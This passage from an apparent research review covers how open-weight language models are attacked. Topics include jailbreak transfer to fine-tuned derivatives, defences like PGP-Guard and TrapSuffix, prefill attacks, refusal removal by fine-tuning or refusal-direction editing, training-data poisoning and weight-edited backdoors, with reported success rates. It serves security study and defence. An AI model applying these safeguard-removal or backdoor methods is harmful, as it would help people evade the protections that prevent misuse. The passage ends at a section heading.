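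Identifying the ancestor this way requires queries, which the attacker in Tan and colleagues' main experiments doesn't make. A real attacker could usually make them by signing up as a customer. The experiments may therefore understate the danger from someone who can test prompts in private and then adjust them after seeing the assistant's replies. If the revised figures for unrelated models are correct, such an attacker could skip identifying the ancestor and try prompts from several public models.

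### Other kinds of adaptation, and a secret transformation

Tan and colleagues tested several ways that companies adapt models, and none stopped attacks from transferring. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap and popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After LoRA, transfer success rates were between 66% and 85% across the eight models. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to improve a model's behaviour, lowered the rates by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Quantised copies had rates of 57% to 86%.

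Existing defences helped a little. Circuit Breaker, the best of six established methods, lowered the attack's transfer success rate from 75% without a defence to 59%, averaged over four model families. It changes the model's internal representations to disrupt harmful answers. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data also left most of the attacks working.

Tan and colleagues' own defence, PGP-Guard, reduced the average to 25%. Before fine-tuning, the company rearranges the public model without changing its answers. It can reorder a layer's hidden units, provided it reorders the weights on both sides to match. It can also multiply some numbers in the attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) by a factor and divide the numbers they are multiplied with by the same factor, so that the product stays the same. The company then fine-tunes the rearranged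 model and keeps the order and the factors secret. These serve as the key, so the method itself can be public, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Rescaling is probably responsible for most of the protection against an attack that never reads the private weights. It affects training because a step of a given size becomes large for some weights and small for others, so the fine-tuned model ends up behaving differently. Reordering alone should have almost no effect, since ordinary training treats hidden units alike whatever their order. Tan and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They estimated that each attempt to get round the defence without the key would take about 12 hours on a graphics processor, which would not deter a well-funded attacker.

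### Transfer to closed models

Closed models from the large developers have no known public ancestor, and most attacks transfer to them poorly. Xu and colleagues used 25 requests to find a single string on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, then added that string to every request in their test set. It worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It worked less often on newer closed models, with rates of 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. GCG's success rate was 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 0% and 4% on the others.

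In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried another attack, which its inventors had designed to transfer well. They prepared strings on three open models and sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over the three targets, strings from Llama 3 8B worked 15% of the time, strings from Qwen 2.5 7B 10% and strings from Vicuna 13B 2%. The highest rate for any pair of models was 22%, for strings from Qwen 2.5 7B against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

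These figures depend heavily on the experiment. Xu's team found that a string from the smaller Vicuna model worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time, while Du's team found that strings from the larger Vicuna model worked against it 2% of the time. The teams used different attacks, requests and judges, so neither figure shows how well jailbreaks from Vicuna transfer in general. Neither team tested any of the leading closed models of 2026.

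A low success rate can also understate the risk, because someone who wants one particular answer can prepare many strings on public models and try them all. If each string succeeds 4% of the time, the chance that at least one works can be higher than 4%, although the operator may notice the failed attempts.

### A defence that stopped transfer completely

Du and colleagues also found that transfer from a public model to an adapted version of the same model could fall to zero for all three open models they studied. They attribute this to LoRA adaptation, but every adapted model in the comparison had also received their defence, TrapSuffix. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of adapting a model from the effect of defending it, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict *One Leak Away*.

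Tan and colleagues' experiments nearly supply the missing control. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, their attack still had transfer success rates of 79% on Llama 3 8B and 82% on Qwen 2.5 7B, two of the models that Du and colleagues used. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks and requests were different, but the defence is still a much more likely cause of the fall than adaptation. A company that has only fine-tuned a public model shouldn't expect the same protection.

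TrapSuffix misleads the attacker's search. Du and colleagues choose about 100 rare tokens as traps and train the model so that strings containing them seem promising by the attacker's measure, even though the model's answers stay harmless. An attacker who follows the measure should either get stuck or end up with a string that contains traps, which the operator can recognise. The attack program AutoDAN stops when the model no longer refuses, and at least 96% of the successes it reported against defended models were false.

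The scoring makes the defence look stronger than it is. Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a failure for the attacker if the attack string contains a trap, even when the model gave the harmful answer. They tested five attacks on three defended models, with 100 requests in each combination, and report 124 real jailbreaks in the 1,500 attempts. That is 8%, compared with 53% for the undefended models. They count 109 of the 124 as traced, which lowers the official rate to about 1% (the paper's abstract gives it as "below 0.01%", apparently by reading the fraction 0.01 as a percentage). The attack designed to transfer produced 91 real jailbreaks in 300 attempts, but its official rate was zero. The lower figures are fair only if the operator checks incoming prompts for traps and blocks those that contain one.

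This rule probably explains little of the drop to zero between the original model and its defended variant, because strings prepared on undefended models generally showed no sign of the traps. But it matters when an attacker can work on the defended model directly.

Strings prepared on an original model never worked on its defended variant, but for some models, strings prepared on the defended variant worked to a limited extent on the original. A company that defends its own copy therefore does not protect others who use the public one, and publishing the defended copy may help attackers target those users.

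Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew some or all of the traps and avoided them, and none succeeded. The evidence is thin, because they used GCG on 25 requests, and GCG had succeeded on only four of 25 against the undefended model. Zero successes in 25 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence).

### When defended models share weaknesses

If a defence becomes popular, attackers can practise on public models that use it. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, attacks prepared on one defended model generally did more damage to other defended models than attacks prepared on an undefended one. A public defended model can therefore be the best surrogate for a private defended model, even if both are hard to attack.

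It is less clear whether this holds for language models. Du and colleagues tested strings from their defended models on other open models, with mixed results. Against Yi 1.5 9B, a Chinese chat model, strings from the defended Qwen worked 51% of the time, compared with 25% for the undefended Qwen. With Llama 3 8B as the source, the defence lowered the rate from 47% to 11%. None of the target models used TrapSuffix, so the experiment doesn't show whether two models with the same defence fail in the same way.

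An attacker could download a public model, apply a published defence to it and practise attacks on the result in private. For TrapSuffix, the attacker's copy would probably have different traps from the company's, since each defender can choose its own. A string that broke the copy might then fail on the company's model, or it might work but carry the copy's traps, so that the company wouldn't recognise it. Testing whether attacks transfer between two defended copies of the same model, each with its own secret traps, would show which happens. The same test would be useful for PGP-Guard, where the attacker can generate as many keys as their computing budget lets them train with.

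### How much do the weights add?

Researchers can test an open model with both attacks that use its weights and black-box attacks, which need only its replies. The table gives the success rates that Xu and colleagues report for two attacks of each kind. TAP is a black-box method that explores many versions of a prompt and drops the unpromising ones before sending them.

| Attack | Uses the weights? | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
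|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | Yes | 98% | 54% | 92% |
| PAIR | No | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| TAP | No | 94% | 4% | 92% |

Access to the weights helped attackers very little on Vicuna and Mistral, because almost any attack worked on those models. Llama 2 resisted black-box attacks much better, and access to its weights raised attackers' success from occasional to certain. White-box access seems to help most against models with strong safeguards.

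However, the comparison favours access to the weights, because it sets a gradient method from 2026 against black-box methods from 2023 and 2024. Access can look much less valuable when the gradient method is older. One of the attacks that Du and colleagues ran on undefended models was a random search that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, 85% to Llama 3 8B and 77% to Vicuna 13B. GCG, an older gradient method with full use of the weights, succeeded on 28%, 7% and 71%. The two attacks had different budgets and string lengths, so the results don't cleanly measure the value of gradients, but they show that an attacker can do very well without them.

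Such a search still needs the probabilities. An operator can withhold them, but an attacker who has the public model from which the private one was built can run their own copy and read its probabilities for as long as they like. Much of the advantage of having the weights may therefore come from unlimited, unobserved testing with detailed feedback, and less of it from the gradients.

The matched GCG figures from *One Leak Away* remain the most direct evidence of how much a public model helps someone attack a private derivative of it. Attacks developed on the public original succeeded between a third and a half as often as attacks developed on the private weights, and better methods have raised the absolute rates considerably. But all the models in these comparisons were small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and most were two or three years old. The comparisons therefore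 don't show how much access to a current frontier model's weights would add to the best current black-box attack.

### What a company can test before it deploys

A company that builds on a public model can test its own assistant with a transfer attack. Its testers develop attack prompts on the public model, keep the ones that work, and send them to the finished assistant with its filters switched on. They should use more than one method, since an assistant can appear safe against GCG but fail against an attack that writes more natural prompts.

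Two comparisons make the results easier to interpret. Sending the same harmful requests without any added text shows whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's refusals, in which case no special attack is needed. Sending prompts prepared on an unrelated public model shows whether the weakness comes from the ancestor. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts that succeeded on the ancestor also work on the assistant, but only 2 of 100 from an unrelated model do. The assistant has probably inherited its weakness, and the company might start from a different model or try a secret transformation. If 28 of the unrelated model's prompts work, rather than 2, changing the ancestor is unlikely to help much, and the company needs stronger safeguards of its own.

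When no attack succeeds, the number of prompts tried still matters. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which may be too high for an assistant that can issue refunds or read patients' records. The company also has to repeat the test when it fine-tunes the model again, compresses it or changes a filter. Because real attackers can read the assistant's replies and revise their prompts, some testers should be free to do the same.

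## Experiments on removing or weakening safeguards

Someone who wants answers that a company's assistant refuses to give can download an open-weight model, modify it until it stops refusing, and ask it instead. The attack doesn't have to work on any other model, because they use the copy they modified.

### Why the safeguards come off

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only on requests that pass through the operator's computers, so they don't affect someone who runs their own copy of a model. The operator of a closed image generator can also label its pictures as artificial, while a local copy of an open one can run without labelling, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI.

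A downloaded model includes the refusals trained into its weights. But a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and developers teach it to refuse afterwards. This later training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

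### Three ways to stop a model refusing

The most direct way to remove or weaken safeguards is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The model then also answers harmful requests that weren't in the training set. This takes little data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used 51 examples.

Another method edits the weights without any training, so it needs much less computation than fine-tuning. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and co-authors found that a single direction in this space separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Someone with the weights can alter them so that the model no longer represents differences along that direction. This stops most refusals and leaves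 the information in other directions intact.

The last method does not change the weights. Each token a language model generates depends partly on the answer so far, so whoever runs the model can write the opening words of the answer, as if the model had already agreed to help, and let it continue from there. They therefore don't need GCG's search for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely.

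Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested more than 20 prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, on current open-weight models from several families in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The attacks worked consistently against all the major models. Some large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, partly resisted generic openings but not openings tailored to the particular model. A defence against fine-tuning would not necessarily stop these attacks, because prefilling does not change the model.

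The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a different study, on tampering, though readers could easily mistake it for an announcement of the previous one. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, took part in both studies.

### How reliably tampering works

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study that Waterloo announced, tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal calculations while it ran. A judge model scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

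Because an attacker can try many settings, the researchers ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because heavy fine-tuning can ruin a model, leaving it willing to agree to any request but possibly unable to give much useful help. When the researchers ignored the limit and maximised only harmfulness, one version of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

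Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for the LoRA version, which takes less compute, so an attacker loses little by using the simplest method.

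A smaller trial tested larger models and found that size gave no protection. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Tse and colleagues argue that the very largest open-weight models are still protected because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and skill. That is probably true for the first person to fine-tune such a model this way, but, as they also point out, that person can post the result for everyone else.

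FAR.AI researchers worked on *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the prefill study and *TamperBench*, so the three are not fully independent. However, OpenAI found much the same when it attacked its own open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing the model's scores on general benchmarks.

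### Models that give way without tampering

Some models hardly need tampering. Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 in Hossain and colleagues' test before anyone altered it.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a report from the network company Cisco, tested eight unaltered open-weight models. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, an automated attacker held a conversation with the model, for example starting with harmless questions and escalating, or rephrasing a request after a refusal. A language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

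| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% to 64% when the attacker could hold a conversation. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

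Cisco's testers had only black-box access and included no closed model for comparison, so their results show how weak these eight models were but not how much more vulnerable openness makes a model. Measuring that would require running the same conversations against closed models, or attacking the same eight models again using their weights. Closed models may well do badly too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures showing that attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time.

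The ranking is also hard to interpret. Cisco credits the low multi-turn rate of Gemma 3 1B to Google's emphasis on safety, but the model may instead have failed to follow long conversations. It has only a billion parameters, by far the fewest of any model tested, and its single-turn rate was above average. Cisco tested no larger Gemma model for comparison. The company sells AI security products, and it warns that its automated judge may have produced false positives and false negatives.

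### What a model can do once it stops refusing

A model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous only if it can also give useful answers. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure both compliance and capability. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

They studied Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples or by editing out the refusal direction. Then they took two measurements. Compliance was the share of dangerous questions that the model answered, from a new set of 1,111 on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy was its score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, which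 tests related knowledge without asking for anything harmful. Multiplying the two gave an estimate of dangerous capability:

dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which supports the view that refusal training does not remove a model's knowledge. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

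The gap therefore widened with model size. If removing safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both cases, the smallest model's estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The released versions would appear almost equally safe in a safety test. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, since it complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards intact.

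The estimate makes small models look more dangerous than they are, because each question has four possible answers. A model that knows nothing gets 25% by guessing and, if it always complies, scores 0.25 for dangerous capability. On a scale where guessing counts as zero, the smallest Llama's accuracy would be 40% and the largest's 80%, a much bigger difference than in the raw scores. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as competent with harmful questions as with the benign ones in the benchmark. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate the danger.

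On harmless trivia questions, a judge usually rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, while models with an edited refusal direction did about as well as before. The largest Llama model was too big for the toolkit on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, so the researchers had to fine-tune a compressed copy with separate software and could not edit its refusal direction. This supports Tse and colleagues' point about cost.

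### A worst-case test before release

Dombrowski and colleagues only removed refusals. A capable attacker could also train the model in the dangerous subject. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. One version learned biology with a web browser. Its training material included public and internal datasets, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. A second version practised on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

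The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In outside tests that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

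Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. An attacker without OpenAI's specialist data might therefore get much of the same benefit.

The cybersecurity version barely improved, and its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps together, o3 and both versions of gpt-oss never succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to a general weakness at long tasks. For example, the models wasted time on slow commands or abandoned promising approaches. The result is therefore a poor guide to later open-weight models, which may handle long tasks better.

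OpenAI fine-tuned its own model, gpt-oss, for harm but did not do the same to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 before testing them, so it probably underestimated what they could do. This strengthens its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. However, Wallace and colleagues admit that larger datasets, better tools or further pretraining might have brought out more ability in gpt-oss. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level. Official evaluators and experts differ on how much such releases add to the overall risk.

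Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed by mid-2025 and found no sign that these companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Some may have done so privately.

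### Safeguards lost by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and co-authors showed that fine-tuning a model even on harmless data could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. If a business offers the weakened model through a website, its customers can misuse it without having access to the weights.

Later studies confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 or 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, and included the results among their cases of safeguard removal. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful with little loss of ability. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it produced an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the deliberate attacks.

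For harmless fine-tuning as well, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of their 40 trials, which produced the figure of 0.35. This method makes sense for an attacker searching for the worst settings. A typical business picks settings to suit its own task, so it should not expect 0.35 and might get a result anywhere in the range. The experiment shows that serious accidental damage is possible but not how often it happens.

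Many models are at risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, searched Hugging Face for models tagged as derivatives of leading small base models and found 2,688 from the 1-to-2-billion-parameter range alone. These are ordinary adaptations, and the count doesn't show how many had lost safeguards. It also excludes untagged derivatives and those that companies keep private.

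There is less evidence about compression. Casper and colleagues list several changes that earlier studies had found could impair safety, including quantisation, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models). But they give no figures for how much safety is typically lost, and they note that nobody had yet tested these changes adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training.

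A business that finds such damage in its own model can add refusal examples to its training data, try gentler training or put a filter in front of the model. It can do this because it runs the model and wants the safeguards to work. A developer trying to stop a hostile user needs a defense that works without the user's cooperation.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

One approach is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that a model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal even if someone removes its refusals. Kyle O'Brien and co-authors tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update of the weights based on a small batch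 of examples. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering the training data looks better than most alternatives, but an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run even thousands of training steps. It may be harder to find material that teaches what the filter removed, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

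An attacker can also supply the missing information without training the model. When O'Brien and his co-authors put relevant information in the prompt, as a textbook or scientific paper might present it, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats. Many models can now search the web for information missing from their training data. Someone who already knows the subject would presumably find better sources than a model that wasn't trained on it, but Casper and colleagues found no direct test of this in large models.

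OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering the pretraining data of gpt-oss. It removed hazardous biological material and cut the data from several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. The two models then did about equally well on biology.

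The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data, though Casper and colleagues count it as a case where filtering failed. A model trained on half of a very large collection can still learn most of what the collection contains. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove a subject altogether. The two results are compatible if filtering works only when it is nearly complete, but a general-purpose model would then lose a lot of knowledge.

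Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works for broad areas of science and engineering but not for simple tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can easily relearn. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Bengio and colleagues think filtering may be the more robust method for open-weight models. These assessments are not fully independent of the experiment, because O'Brien and Stephen Casper worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the Casper review, and Casper was also in the writing group for Bengio's report.

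### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make the finished model hard to alter, without changing the pretraining data. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. Others disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful content or use unlearning to erase harmful knowledge.

These defences have performed much better in their developers' tests than in tests by other teams. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse unlearning. One reason the defences fail is that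 developers usually train each one against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the data or the training speed until an attack succeeds.

Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that already had such defences. One used Circuit Breaker, the best established defence in Tan and colleagues' experiments on transferred prompts, but it did little against someone who could change the weights. Another used TAR, which lowered the score under the worst attack from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

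The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve, since most questions offer ten options. The deliberate attacks still produced an average harmfulness score of at least 0.70.

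Four other defences had almost no effect on the deliberate attacks on two of the models. Hossain and colleagues then tuned the settings of two of these defences against a weaker attack, a short training run on mostly harmless data. With the right settings, one of them, Booster, cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B. No version of either defence brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

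These defences may be more useful against accidents than against determined attackers. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the CRL method lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but had no effect on the average for deliberate attacks. A developer worried about careless customers might accept a small loss in the model's ability for this protection, but it offers little to one worried about weapons, because a single successful attacker can publish the altered model.

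### How many altered models are in circulation

Many people have already done this. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 prolific publishers. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page that holds a model's or dataset's files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360:

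| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

Two thirds of the repositories hold compressed copies, so the number of distinct altered models is much smaller than the total. The copies run on cheaper hardware, and they keep a model available if the hub deletes the original. The study also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, or have one as the default.

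An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), gathered 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". That figure is close to the later study's 17,727, and both count search results before sorting. Neither study found a decline in uncensored models, although treating 17,104 as the total for 2025 and 12,360 as the total for 2026 would suggest one.

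Both methods miss altered models whose publishers avoid the obvious words, and a model's description can overstate what the alteration achieved. GPT-5 will also have misclassified some repositories. Given these counts, anyone who wants a model without refusals can probably download one and doesn't need to know how to make it. The counts don't measure how many people use these models, or how many of those users want help with anything more harmful than fiction the original model would have refused to write.

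## Experiments on hidden changes to published weights, and on detecting them

Unlike someone who downloads an uncensored model, an organisation that installs a model with a backdoor doesn't know what it is getting, because the model passes the usual tests and refuses the usual harmful requests. When the backdoor's trigger appears, the model might write insecure code for the organisation's own programmers.

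If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the developer unknowingly publishes the backdoor under its own name, but the attacker can't control the rest of the training or test the result before release. Someone who alters and republishes finished weights can do both, but has to persuade people to download the altered copy.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of average length.

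For the study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They used a harmless backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

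The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoored Llama still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

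Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set.

But the researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, a question on which earlier studies disagree. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, may also need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to today's biggest models is an extrapolation.

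According to Fortune (2025), the researchers thought the gibberish behaviour was unlikely to pose a significant risk in frontier models. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, was more worried about a phrase that makes a model ignore its safety training. The fine-tuning experiment produced this behaviour, but the poisoned data was added in the last stage of training, so no later training could have removed its effect.

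### A demonstration for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she first fine-tuned it to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

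Her ten examples are consistent with the figure of 250 documents because she ran the fine-tuning herself, so they didn't have to get through a developer's data filters or survive any later training. Other work on code models also suggests that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a backdoor.

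A single demonstration can show that an attack is possible and roughly what it costs, but not how often such attempts fail or whether they work on most models. Digital Trends doesn't name the model, give a success rate or say whether the insecure code appeared only after a trigger. If it appeared for ordinary requests, a company could find the flaw with a normal security check of the code the model generates. Digital Trends also reports that larger models were easier to compromise, which agrees with an earlier study cited by Souly and colleagues.

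### Editing the weights directly

A republisher can also change selected weights directly, without poisoned examples. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on 18 published models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 carry information forward in a running summary of the text.

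The program used gradients to select which weights to change and kept adjusting them until the trigger produced a chosen output. In the main test, the output was a short, harmless marker.

| Result with the short marker | Models |
|---|---|
| Worked with the standard size of edit | GPT-2, Phi-2, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B |
| Worked only with larger edits | OLMo 2 7B, gpt-oss-20b |
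| Worked with three of four triggers | Gemma 2 2B |
| No success recorded | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, StableLM 2 1.6B, Gemma 4 31B, Mamba-2 2.7B, RWKV-7 2.9B |

The models in the last row may still be vulnerable. Most results come from one run per model, the settings varied, and the records for Mamba-2 and Gemma 4 are incomplete. RWKV-7 had a different target output from the others. Tanveer cites another team's work, which used a different procedure, as a reason not to treat Gemma 4 as resistant.

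Editing Phi-2 took five and a half minutes and changed 6,092 of its 2.8 billion weights. On eight ordinary test passages, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. But of the six edited models compared this way, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in behaviour. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on the same passages rose from 33 to nearly 10,900, a change that almost any test would reveal.

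Tanveer also tried to plant requests to run a program, like those an AI agent sends to its tools. These would be more useful to an attacker than a marker word. The attempt succeeded on GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, but failed on Phi-2 even after 10,000 steps. The experiments checked only whether the models wrote the request, and a real agent might have refused to carry it out.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

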